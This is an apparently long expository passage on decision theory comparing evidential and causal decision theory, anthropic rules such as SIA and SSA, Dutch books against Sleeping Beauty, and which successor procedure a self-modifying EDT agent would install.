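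Another participant objected that the robots that dislike smoking would not want the change. Their successors would never smoke, but the robots do not know this, because they do not know which utility function the successor will consult. If every robot built such a successor, a robot would learn nothing from building one, and would think its successor 50% likely to smoke. A robot that likes smoking would value this at 0.5 × 10 = 5, and one that dislikes it at 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. The robots that dislike smoking would therefore refuse, so there is no equilibrium in which every robot switches.

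Once the robots that aren't smoke-lovers refuse to build a CDT successor, building one is evidence that a robot is a smoke-lover. If all smoke-lovers built one, a robot that built one could expect −90, while a robot that kept EDT could expect to survive, so smoke-lovers would refuse too.

The payoffs still allow an equilibrium of the worse kind. Suppose the other robots build CDT successors only when they act at random, and smoke-lovers build them 1.25 times as often. A robot that builds one is then about 55.6% likely to be a smoke-lover. To a smoke-lover, building one is worth 0.556 × (−90), or about −50, the same as keeping EDT. Smoke-lovers are therefore indifferent between the two, and the robots switch to CDT barely more often than they would by accident.

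The objector also considered a robot that disliked smoking and wrote its own preferences into a CDT successor. The successor would certainly not smoke, but choosing to write those preferences would be evidence of the robot's true utility function, which would probably remove any reason to switch. Letting the successor choose between the written function and the true one would probably also reveal too much. The first commenter accepted the objection and added that a robot that does not settle its policy once and for all has reason to distrust its future self.

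#### Does the example favour CDT?

Another commenter argued that the robots' calculation is inconsistent. When a smoke-lover estimates its chance of survival, it allows that it may not be a smoke-lover, but it uses a smoke-lover's utilities throughout. If it averaged over both utility functions, its choice would not be evidence of which one it had. With equal numbers of each kind of robot, smoking would add 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5 to expected utility, so every robot would smoke, including those that dislike it.

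The same commenter changed the payoffs to produce a case where CDT does worse. Smoking is now worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy and −90 to one that will survive, while abstaining is worth 0. The other robots never want to smoke. A smoke-lover that uses EDT takes smoking as proof that it is a smoke-lover and will be destroyed, so it expects 10 and smokes. One that uses CDT keeps its 50% estimate of being destroyed, calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. The smoke-lover would therefore lose 10 by switching to CDT.

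Some readers think CDT is right to abstain there. One compared the robots to people who find a sword that helps the good and torments the evil, but who do not know which they are. Someone with no other information should leave the sword alone if most people are evil. A good person who felt a warm glow at the thought of holding it could safely pick it up, but the robots cannot observe any such feeling.

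Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed, and that the lesson may be to avoid this kind of ignorance rather than to adopt CDT. A smoke-lover that could read its own utility function would know that the hunter was coming whatever it did. It would then smoke even if it followed EDT, because its utility would be −90 if it smoked and −100 if it didn't.

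## Copies, simulations and uncertainty about which one you are

Demski's robots do not know what they want, but an agent can also be unsure which of several identical agents it is, for example because a predictor may be simulating it or someone has copied it. EDT then needs a probability for each possibility, which ordinary conditioning does not supply. The agent needs another rule to assign these probabilities, and its choice of rule can create or remove a reason to modify itself.

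### Two rules for counting observers

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman called Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Thirders answer 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. Halfers answer 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once.

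These answers come from two rules. Let nₓ(w) be the number of observers in world w who observe x. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the agent multiplies the prior probability of each world by nₓ(w), so it favours worlds with more observers in its position. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), it multiplies by nₓ(w)/n(w), where n(w) is the number of observers in w who belong to a chosen reference class, the group it regards itself as a random member of. In both cases, it then rescales the results to add up to 1.

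The reference class can range from every observer in the world to only those who observe x. With the smallest class, the fraction is always 1, so the agent rules out worlds where nobody observes x and leaves the relative probabilities of the other worlds unchanged.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* adapts an example from Joe Carlsmith in which the versions of SSA give different answers. Ten people enter a room. If a fair coin lands heads, one person picked at random gets a red jacket. If it lands tails, all ten do. The table gives the probability of tails for someone who wakes up in the Sleeping Beauty problem and for someone who finds she has a red jacket.

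| Rule | Sleeping Beauty | Red jacket |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 2/3 | 10/11 |
| SSA, everyone in the experiment | 1/2 | 10/11 |
| SSA, minimal class | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### When the agent may be a simulation

Suppose the predictor in transparent Newcomb is perfect and makes her prediction by simulating the agent in front of two full boxes. The predictor fills the real box B only if the simulated agent takes one box. An agent that sees two full boxes cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation, and it cares only about the real agent's money. Let s be the probability it assigns to being the simulation.

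If it takes one box, the real agent gets $1,000,000 in either case, because the real agent and the simulation make the same choice. If it takes both and is the simulation, the predictor leaves the real box B empty and the real agent gets $1,000. If it takes both and is the real agent, it gets $1,001,000. So

V(one-box) = $1,000,000

V(two-box) = 1,000s + 1,001,000(1 − s) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000s dollars

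One-boxing is better if s is above 0.1%. An agent that plans to take one box should think s is 1/2 under either rule, since the simulation and the real agent both see a full box.

This calculation keeps s the same for both actions, but an EDT agent can also treat its action as evidence about whether it is the simulation. Because the predictor is perfect, a real agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one. If the agent takes both, it must therefore be the simulation, so V(two-box) falls to $1,000 and the agent takes one box even if it began with a much smaller s, provided s was not zero. Without the possibility of simulation, the agent would have paid up to $999,000 in advance for a one-boxing procedure, but here the procedure is worth nothing to it because it will take one box anyway.

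Counterfactual mugging changes in the same way if, whenever the coin lands tails, Omega simulates its request for $100 to find out whether to pay the $10,000. Exactly one agent hears the request whichever way the coin lands, so SIA and SSA with the minimal reference class both leave the probability of tails at 50%. Paying therefore has the same expected value as before the toss, $4,950, and the agent pays without having committed itself beforehand.

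Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, applies this reasoning to XOR blackmail. He argues that anyone a predictor simulates must be unsure whether they are in the simulation, since a simulation they could recognise would not serve its purpose. In his view, this uncertainty makes decision theories "more updateless", because the agent reasons as if it did not yet know its position in the problem.

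In the stock-market version, suppose the researcher always simulates the agent reading his message, whether or not there is a scandal, and the agent cares only about the real agent's losses. At least one agent reads the message in every case, so under SSA with the minimal class, reading it rules nothing out. The agent values paying at −$100.2 million and refusing at −$0.6 million, as it did before the message. Under SIA, the values are about −$100.1 million and −$1.2 million. The agent refuses under both rules, so the commitment that was worth $99.6 million is now worth nothing.

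The agent does not have to be sure that the researcher uses a simulation. If it thinks he does so with probability r and otherwise predicts perfectly by other means, SSA with the minimal class gives

P(scandal | message, refuse) = 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.996r)

Refusing is better once r exceeds about 0.2%. The threshold is this low because scandals are rare, so even a small chance of being a simulation in a world without a scandal outweighs the chance of a scandal.

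All these results require the predictor to create something that the agent could be. A researcher who proves a theorem about the agent's code does not obviously create such a thing, and neither does the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker if she judges honesty from a face. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* suggests that an agent might identify with a prediction even when nobody runs a simulation. If being the same agent depends only on behaviour or function, an accurate prediction of the agent's action may count as a copy. This claim is much stronger than the claim that a detailed simulation might be conscious of its surroundings, and an agent that rejects the stronger claim will still want to modify itself.

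The agent must also care about what happens to the real agent. A simulated agent that wants only the money in front of it will take both boxes, and so will its real counterpart.

The same uncertainty gives a CDT agent a reason to one-box. In the standard Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that thinks it is 50% likely to be the simulation values one-boxing at $499,500 more than two-boxing, because in the simulation its action causes the predictor to fill the box. The probability of being the simulation can depend on whether the agent is a halfer or a thirder. The paper describes a predictor who is 75% accurate because she simulates the agent half the time and fills the box at random otherwise. A halfer thinks it is 1/4 likely to be the simulation, and a thirder 1/3. Both probabilities are far above the roughly 0.1% that a CDT agent needs to prefer one-boxing.

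### A bet shared between copies

Uncertainty about copies can make an EDT agent act against its earlier plans even without a predictor. Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many copies of the agent will be created, with one on heads and two on tails. Each copy can accept a bet that adds $1 to a shared account if the coin landed tails and removes $3 if it landed heads. The copies care only about the account, cannot tell which copy they are, and all make the same choice.

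Before the toss, a policy of accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3 = −$0.50, so the agent would like its copies to refuse.

A copy that wakes and uses SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3. If it accepts the bet, it expects the other copy to accept too, so on tails the account gains $2. Accepting is worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = +$0.33, so the copy accepts. This calculation counts the second copy twice, once by making tails more probable and once by doubling the winnings on tails.

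SSA restricted to the copies leaves the probability of tails at 1/2. Accepting is then worth −$0.50 again, and the copy refuses.

The doubled winnings come from EDT. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) describes how EDT and CDT differ when a player returns to the same decision point without remembering earlier visits. An EDT player who considers a different action assumes that she also takes it on every other visit. A CDT player assumes that she changes only the present action, even though this may mean evaluating a pattern of play that she could not have chosen as a strategy before the game.

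CDT can therefore be combined with SIA without counting the second copy twice:

| Theory and rule | Value of accepting | Accepts if the loss on heads is below |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with SIA | +$0.33 | $4 |
| EDT with SSA over the copies | −$0.50 | $2 |
| CDT with SIA | −$0.33 | $2 |
| CDT with SSA over the copies | −$1.00 | $1 |

The best policy before the toss is to accept the bet if the loss on heads is below $2. EDT with SSA and CDT with SIA both follow this policy. EDT with SIA accepts too many bets, and CDT with SSA accepts too few. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) has a similar example, in which an agent chooses between an option worth 5 on heads and one worth 2 at each of two awakenings on tails. Before the toss, the first option has an expected value of 2.5 and the second 2, but an evidential thirder who wakes up values them at 5/3 and 8/3 and chooses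 the second.

An EDT agent that uses SIA would pay up to $0.50 before the toss to prevent its copies from accepting. It could commit them to refusing, install CDT, or keep EDT and replace SIA with SSA. The last option changes how its successors form beliefs, but not how they use those beliefs to choose. Once the copies have woken, however, they regard a commitment to refuse as a loss of $0.33.

An agent of this kind can even accept, one by one, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, known as a Dutch book. The philosopher Briggs devised one in 2010 for evidential thirders in the Sleeping Beauty problem, and DiGiovanni restates it. In a version with small bonuses that make each bet attractive, Beauty accepts a bet on Sunday that wins $15.20 on heads and loses $14.90 on tails. Each time she wakes, she accepts another that loses $19.90 on heads and wins $5.10 on tails. She values the waking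 bet at about $0.17 because she expects to win it twice on tails. In total, she loses $4.70 whichever way the coin lands.

On Sunday she could instead commit to taking only the first bet, which is worth $0.15. Making this commitment leaves her $4.85 better off. Switching to CDT may not protect her in general, because *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a sure loss for causal thirders in a generalised version of the problem.

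### Double counting without extra copies

The number of copies does not have to depend on the coin. DiGiovanni discusses an example by Paul Christiano in which an agent thinks a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true and checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator shows "true". Christiano thinks the agent should clearly bet as if the statement were 99% likely to be true, but that an EDT agent that updates may accept much worse odds.

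To see why, suppose that N copies of the agent each use their own calculator, that all those who see "true" choose alike, and that each cares about their total winnings. They can bet on the statement, winning $1 if it is true and losing $1,000 if it is false. An EDT agent that updates to 99% values accepting at

0.99 × 0.99N × 1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × 1,000 ≈ $0.88N

If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see "true" and win, whereas if it is false, only 1% see "true" and lose. The agent uses the calculator's reliability twice, first to form its belief and then to count the copies that accept. Before any copy checks its calculator, the policy of accepting on "true" has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01N × 1,000, or about −$4.51N. A copy that double counts in this way will risk up to $9,801 to win $1, although the policy is profitable on average only if the possible loss is below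 $99.

SSA avoids this only with the minimal reference class. If the reference class contains all N copies, the agent still updates to 99% and counts twice. With the minimal class, it stays at 50%, because some copy sees "true" whether or not the statement is true, and counting the copies then gives the correct limit of $99. Christiano concludes that an EDT agent should not update its probabilities on its observations before calculating expected utility, because the calculation already has the same effect as updating.

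The example also depends on what the agent cares about and which copies' choices it counts as matching its own. An agent that cares only about its own winnings should update to 99%, since the other copies' bets do not matter to it. If the copies that see "false" would bet against the statement at the same odds, and the agent counts their choices as matching its own, the limit is again $99, whatever the agent believes about the statement.

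DiGiovanni mentions another objection, that EDT with anthropic updating can lead an agent to "manage the anthropic news". For example, suppose a fair coin has already been flipped, and a charity receives $10 if it landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. An agent that cares only about the charity can order a machine to create nine copies of the agent, each in its present state of mind, if the coin landed heads. Under SIA, placing the order raises the agent's probability of heads from 1/2 to 10/11 and the charity's expected income from $5 to about $9.09. The agent would therefore let the machine take up to about $4.09 of the charity's money for the order, even though the copies do not help the charity. Before facing this decision, the agent would want to commit itself not to place the order.

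### Conitzer's Dutch book

In the cases above, an EDT agent can avoid its losses by choosing a suitable rule for counting observers. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) presents a case where halfers and thirders agree on the probabilities and an EDT agent is still certain to lose.

Experimenters wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday and erase her memory in between. A first coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite". Her net gains are:

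| Second coin | First bet | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |

The first bet has an expected gain of 1, so she accepts it. If she then wakes in a white room, three possibilities are equally likely: it is Monday and Tuesday's room is grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room is black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. The probability that the second coin landed "opposite" is therefore 2/3.

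She faces the same problem in the white and black rooms, so accepting in one is strong evidence that she accepts in the other. An EDT agent values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and takes the bet. A CDT agent counts only the present bet, expects it to pay 22, less than its price of 24, and refuses.

According to Conitzer, the EDT agent goes wrong by considering a biased selection of cases. In a white room, she counts the gains her policy brings in black rooms, but she has already ruled out the one case in which it loses money there, a black room on Monday followed by a grey room. Before the experiment, she has not ruled out any case, and a policy of accepting the second bet has an expected loss of 3, so she would pay up to 3 to commit to refusing it.

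Switching from SIA to SSA does not help, because both give 2/3. Briggs proved that evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books, but Conitzer points out that the proof assumes Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. Here the rooms look different, although the difference is irrelevant to her decision.

Beauty could avoid the loss by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable unless she has a special reason to believe the colour affects her decisions. Similarly, if Kim is kind to a person on her left, observers will normally expect her to be kind to people on her right. The argument also works if Beauty is only 99% confident that her choices match.

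Memory loss is not essential either. In Conitzer's second version, two psychological twins with a shared account may wake in separate rooms at the same time, and each treats her own choice as evidence of the other's. Together they face the same sure loss. The bookmakers need no information that the twins lack, because each bookmaker can be in the same position as the twin he bets with.

Conitzer calls this a serious blow to EDT but notes that the argument concerns choices that are evidence of similar choices by the agent or someone like it. It does not apply directly to choices that are evidence of a lesion or a demon's prediction. A defender of EDT might therefore restrict the theory to evidence about things like lesions and predictions, though Conitzer doubts that this can be done coherently.

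### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni accepts the calculations but denies that they refute the combination of EDT and SIA. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, and no bookmaker can exploit her. If she cannot commit, she has to decide when she wakes. By then she thinks tails is more likely and expects to accept on both days, so the second bet is good by her beliefs at that time. The two bets looked bad as a package on Sunday, but he does not think this shows that those beliefs are mistaken.

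DiGiovanni's opponents may reply that an agent does not really believe in SIA if it would bind itself to act as though SIA were false. DiGiovanni answers that EDT compares only the actions available at the time. A commitment removes some actions, and an agent can use its beliefs to choose among the rest. In *Against dynamic consistency*, he adds that he sees no independent reason to judge whether an agent "wins" from any perspective other than its own at the time.

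He also thinks beliefs should depend on evidence and not on the agent's decision theory. Otherwise, someone unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT would have to adjust her opinion about a coin to match her confidence in each theory, and might also have to adjust it depending on whether she cared about her copies.

DiGiovanni's positive argument, which doesn't involve bets, starts from how likely the agent was to exist in a given world w. If the agent was equally likely to be any observer in w, its chance of observing x, given that it exists, is nₓ(w)/n(w), the fraction of observers in w who observe x. If the agent was certain to exist in any suitable world, this gives SSA with a wide reference class. If its chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, n(w) cancels, which gives SIA.

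Refusing to update doesn't always lead to better bets either. Suppose that everyone with a red jacket in the example above can accept a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. An agent that cares only about its own money, uses SSA with the minimal class and thinks heads is 50% likely will accept, expecting to gain $2. But before the toss, its chance of getting the jacket on heads was only 1 in 10, so the expected value of a policy of accepting is 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −$0.25. Under SIA, the probability of heads is 1/11, so the agent would refuse. In this case, the agent that doesn't update is the one that would pay to commit to refusing before the toss.

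DiGiovanni's argument distinguishes whether a belief rule is true from whether it is worth keeping as a guide to later choices. The argument gives an EDT agent no reason to leave its successor free to accept the second bet. A commenter on the essay noted that an agent might not want to fix a particular policy in advance, because its future self may have more computing power. The agent should then make its successor updateless in general. If most agents did so, most later agents would no longer update in this way, which the commenter found odd if updating is correct.

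DiGiovanni agreed that such an agent should become updateless, but only with respect to the probabilities it holds when it makes the change. Those probabilities may already reflect anthropic updating on everything it has learned. He saw nothing odd in this, since being bound by a predecessor gives an agent a reason not to update, which an unbound agent lacks.

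## Which procedure an EDT agent would adopt

So far the agent has mostly compared keeping EDT with one particular change, such as a commitment to refuse a blackmailer. An agent that can rewrite itself completely can choose among all the programs it can write. It installs the one with the highest expected utility conditional on being installed, according to its beliefs when it makes the change. Decision theorists have nicknamed this successor Son-of-EDT. The name is based on how the agent selects the successor, not on how the successor makes decisions, so the successor might be FDT, updateless EDT or a procedure that nobody has named.

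### Imitating a timeless agent

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) introduced a forerunner of FDT that also treats an agent's decision as the output of a computation. He claimed that an evidential or causal agent that could modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems.

He calls the problems in this class decision-determined. Their outcomes may depend on chance and on what sort of choice the agent makes at any point, including choices it has yet to make, but on nothing else about the agent. Newcomb's problem qualifies even if the predictor is only 90% accurate, because she responds only to her forecast of the choice. The smoking lesion problem does not qualify, because the lesion affects the outcome separately from anything the agent decides.

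The restriction excludes unfair problems. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without thinking about consequences. An expected utility maximiser that could rewrite itself would add a rule to choose alphabetically in that one situation.

His argument uses three imaginary agents. In a decision-determined problem, each pattern of choices leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities for every agent. Gloria knows these outcomes and probabilities and always makes the choices with the highest expected utility, so no other agent can systematically do better. Elan is an evidential agent choosing which program to install. He cares only about outcomes, so two programs that lead to the same outcomes are worth the same to him, even if they decide at different times. By this standard, no program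 is worth more than Gloria's.

Yudkowsky spells out the last step for a causal agent, Reena, who does not know which problems she will face. She cannot make a separate resolution for each one, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do, and in effect becomes Gloria. He designed timeless decision theory to match Gloria on these problems. He also notes that an agent could value its present way of thinking so much that no reward would persuade it to change, and the argument does not apply to such an agent.

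One of his examples, Newcomb's Soda, shows how an EDT agent comes to want Gloria's choice. The agent drinks one of two sodas, assigned at random, and then chooses between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. The first soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate, and everyone who drinks it receives $1,000,000 after the study. The second produces an unconscious desire for vanilla and brings no reward. Eating vanilla pays an extra $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who ate each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

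With the ice cream in front of it, an EDT agent values chocolate at 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000, so it eats chocolate. Before the experimenter picks the soda, a commitment to either flavour is no evidence about which soda the agent will drink. Committing to vanilla is then worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate $500,000, so the agent prefers to commit to vanilla, which is also what Gloria would eat.

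The argument has two gaps. First, Yudkowsky's definition covers only choices that the agent definitely faces at some point, and in counterfactual mugging an agent that sees tails never faces the request for $100, so his claim does not settle what an EDT agent wants its successor to do about muggings. Second, the argument depends on Elan's expectations agreeing with Gloria's. They can differ if Elan has already learned how part of the problem turned out, or if installing a program gives him different evidence from making the choices the program would make.

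### Two exceptions to plain FDT

Suppose Omega's coin has landed heads, Omega has asked for $100, and the agent can rewrite itself before answering. An FDT successor would pay, but the EDT agent now regards paying as losing $100 for nothing.

An EDT agent may still want FDT for later problems, including muggings in which Omega has not yet tossed the coin. Each of those muggings is worth $4,950 to an agent that pays. The EDT agent can adopt FDT with an exemption for the present request, which is worth $100 more than plain FDT, provided that no later predictor treats the agent differently because of the exemption.

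An EDT agent wants exemptions for facts it has already learned. Son-of-CDT exempts every prediction that the change comes too late to influence, even if the agent does not know what was predicted.

FDT can also be a poor successor for an agent that will meet a player who is similar to it but does not run the same program. Suppose the two play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The agent thinks that the other player will cooperate with probability 0.9 if it cooperates and 0.2 if it defects. EDT's values are

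V(cooperate) = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

V(defect) = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4

An FDT agent needs to know why the choices match. If it finds no function that determines the behaviour of both players, it treats the other player's probability of cooperating as some constant c. Cooperating is then worth 2c and defecting is worth 1 + 2c, so the agent defects. An EDT agent therefore values an FDT successor at 1.4 and a successor that cooperates at 1.8.

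A supporter of FDT could reply that similar players share part of their reasoning, and that a good graph of logical dependencies would include the shared part. An FDT agent would then cooperate too. But Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given, so their theory does not determine how similar the players must be for an FDT agent to cooperate.

The calculation assumes that the correlation continues after the successor is installed, so that the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 still apply to the successor's choice. This may be wrong. If the players tend to match because both follow EDT, then once EDT is replaced, the other player might cooperate with probability c whatever the successor does. An FDT successor would then get 1 + 2c. If c is above 0.4, this is more than 1.8, and the EDT agent would prefer switching to FDT over keeping EDT.

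### Why the successor may not be updateless EDT

Updateless EDT avoids both problems if it uses the distribution the agent has at the moment of the change. It refuses a request that the agent has already heard and cooperates with the similar player.

Part 3 of the condition for keeping EDT requires that installing a successor bring no news or benefit beyond those of the policy it carries out. If that holds, no successor can be better than updateless EDT, because updateless EDT chooses the best policy.

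Finnveden rejects this assumption. Choosing a successor is a different decision from those the successor will make, and it may be evidence about different agents. In his example, Alice follows EDT, and she and Bob must each deploy a successor. Each successor will then decide whether to pay $1 to send the other side $10. Neither side can observe anything about the other's choices.

Alice and Bob can each deploy one of two successors, an updateless EDT agent or a program called defect-bot that never pays. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either. She is almost certain that two updateless successors would make the same choice, but she doesn't consider her own choice of successor evidence about what Bob or any successor will do.

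Alice's updateless successor would pay. If it pays, Bob's successor also pays in the half of cases where Bob deployed an updateless one, so Alice's successor values paying at 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. It values not paying at about $0, because it expects Bob's updateless successor would then not pay either.

Alice sees this differently. Let b be her probability that Bob's successor pays. Her choice of program does not change b, so

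V(deploy updateless EDT) = 10b − 1

V(deploy defect-bot) = 10b

Alice deploys defect-bot and saves $1. If Bob is in the same position, he does the same and both get nothing, although two updateless successors would have earned $9 each. Alice can work this out, but deploying an updateless successor would not be evidence that Bob had deployed one.

The result changes if Alice's choice of successor is evidence about Bob's. Suppose that deploying an updateless successor raises her probability that Bob has deployed one by d, and that Bob's updateless successor would pay. Alice then expects to gain 10d − 1 dollars by deploying hers, so she deploys it if d is above 10%. Finnveden adds that updateless successors would be much better than defect-bots if each side could see what the other had deployed.

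Son-of-EDT and updateless EDT can choose differently in Newcomb's Soda, even though it has no second player. Suppose the updateless successor decides what to eat only after drinking the soda, and believes the 90% figures apply to its own choice. It uses the probabilities from before it drank, but under those probabilities eating chocolate is still evidence of having drunk the chocolate soda, so it eats chocolate. The original agent chooses its successor before the soda is assigned, so it values this successor at $500,000 and a rule to eat vanilla at $501,000.

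The table compares the three candidates under the assumptions above, with updateless EDT using the agent's probabilities at the moment of the change.

| Problem and moment of change | FDT | Updateless EDT | Son-of-EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, before the toss | $4,950 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after the request | −$100 | $0 | $0 |
| Dilemma with a similar player | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
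| Newcomb's Soda, before drinking | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Some decision theorists think these counterexamples are only a weak objection to updateless theories. Any proof that agents using a theory would choose that same theory needs assumptions, and a natural one is that outcomes depend only on an agent's policy, not on how or when the agent settles on it. Under this assumption, Alice's decision to deploy a successor that pays would be the same evidence about Bob as the successor's own decision to pay.

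However, this is a strong assumption. Consider a person who decides whether to program an AI system to take some action, and the superintelligent system that considers the same action a thousand years later. The person's decision probably correlates mostly with the decisions of other people, and perhaps of other evolved species, while the system's decision probably correlates with those of other superintelligences. If so, these correlations give the person no reason to let the system make concessions to other superintelligences.

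### Looking for evidence about correlations

Because Son-of-EDT cooperates on the basis of the original agent's correlations, it may want to find out what they were. Finnveden measures a correlation by a difference in probability:

d(B | A) = P(B cooperates | A cooperates) − P(B cooperates | A does not)

For example, suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Before paying, each can look up evidence that shows whether d is 0.5 or 0.1 for both of them, and each thinks the two values are equally likely. If d is 0.5, Alice's paying is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. If d is 0.1, it is worth 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −$0.70. Always paying is therefore worth −$0.10 on average, while paying only when the correlation is strong (d = 0.5) is worth $0.25. Alice would want her successor to look up the evidence if this cost less than $0.25.

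Correlations can also be asymmetric. Alice's choice may be strong evidence about Bob's while his is little evidence about hers, for instance because he has already learned something about what she did. Finnveden considers a circle in which Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's, each with d = 0.5, with no evidence in the other direction. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others.

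If Alice sends money to Bob, this suggests Bob will send money to Carol, which does not help Alice. If she sends money to Carol, this suggests Bob will send money to Alice, so her expected gain is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. Each person therefore helps the person whose choice is evidence about theirs. Alice helps Carol even though Alice's own choice is not evidence about what Carol will do.

Now suppose that each correlation is either perfect or absent, with equal probability and independently of the others, and that anyone can find out about one of them for 10 cents. Alice can follow one of these policies, and if her choice correlates with Bob's, he will follow the matching one:

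| Alice's policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Always pay Carol | 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 |
| Pay Carol if Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's | 0.25 × 3 − 0.5 − 0.1 = $0.15 |
| Pay Carol if Carol's choice is evidence about Alice's | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 − 0.1 = $0.90 |

Alice would avoid paying for nothing if she found out whether her choice is evidence about Bob's. But if she adopts this policy and Bob does the same, he will pay her only if his choice is evidence about Carol's, which halves what she can expect to receive. Under the last policy, Bob pays Alice whenever her choice is evidence about his, and she still avoids half of her own payments. An EDT agent would therefore want its successor to investigate who could have taken their own choices as evidence about the original agent's.

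If the successor takes the original agent's actual choice as given, no other choice can be evidence about that choice, so every d falls to zero and the successor has no reason to help anyone. Finnveden guesses that the successor can safely use any information that the original agent's action did not cause, as long as the agents do not predict one another. Such information raises some correlations and lowers others but leaves the average unchanged.

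A successor can also learn too much about its own bargaining position. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, and both would benefit from a deal in which whoever gains it helps the other. If Alice learns before committing that she is the one who gains power, she may no longer have a reason to take part. An EDT agent would want a successor that keeps to such deals. Finnveden thinks this should not be hard to arrange, but knows of no neat algorithm for it and is also unsure exactly how a successor should work out its parent's correlations.

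### Uncertainty about mathematics

Evidence about correlations can come from thinking as well as from observation. Alice might know everything about how she and Bob make decisions and still need to work out how strongly their choices correlate. More generally, an agent's probabilities for mathematical statements change as it computes, even if it observes nothing new.

An EDT agent can also abandon a good policy after doing a calculation. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a binary digit of π that the agent has not calculated. If the digit is 0, Omega asks for the $100. If it is 1, Omega pays the $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 if asked. An agent that thinks both digits equally likely values a policy of paying at $4,950, as it would before a coin toss, but it no longer favors that policy once it has calculated that the digit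 is 0.

The EDT agent must therefore change its procedure before it calculates the digit, even if Omega has not spoken to it yet. The commitment is also stranger than in the original problem, where a coin that landed heads could have landed tails, because here the successor pays for the sake of a case that turns out to be mathematically impossible.

In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, greater computing power can make an agent poorer. Newcomb's predictor has less computing power than the agent, so the agent can work out what she predicted before it chooses. An EDT agent then knows what is in box B as surely as if it had looked, so it takes both boxes. If the predictor foresees this with 99% accuracy, the agent can expect $11,000. Before it works out the prediction, it values a rule of taking only box B at $990,000.

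*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* handles this case by choosing the policy with an early stage of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. At that stage the prediction is still uncertain, so the choice of policy can still count as evidence about the prediction.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* treats the question as one of a family of problems in which a limited agent tries to direct a more powerful one. In most applications, the limited agent is a human and the more powerful one is an AI system. In this case, they are the same agent at different times.

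Delegating to a successor is much harder when the successor will learn mathematical facts than when it will make ordinary observations. An agent preparing for a coin toss can write down what to do after heads and after tails, and it understands that policy completely. But it cannot list every theorem its successor might prove or work out the right response to each, so it has to install a program that will do reasoning the agent cannot yet do, and trust the program to use that reasoning well.

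On this account, being updateless about mathematics is much the same as choosing a successor. A weak early agent selects the program that will run when more computing power is available. The account leaves open which rule the early agent should use. If it uses EDT, it selects Son-of-EDT.

### How long an early choice should bind

If the early agent decides too soon, its probabilities may be little better than guesses, but if it waits too long, it may already have learned facts that make a good commitment look bad. Competition makes this worse, because agents that each want to commit first have a reason to stop thinking sooner.

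The π version of the mugging shows how costly a bad early estimate can be. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the digit being one that brings the $10,000, and Omega demands D dollars otherwise. A policy of paying is worth 10,000p − D(1 − p) dollars, so the agent commits to it if D is below 10,000p/(1 − p). If p is 50%, the limit is $10,000. An agent that had carelessly set p at 99% would commit its successor to pay up to $990,000, and the successor would have to pay even after discovering the mistake.

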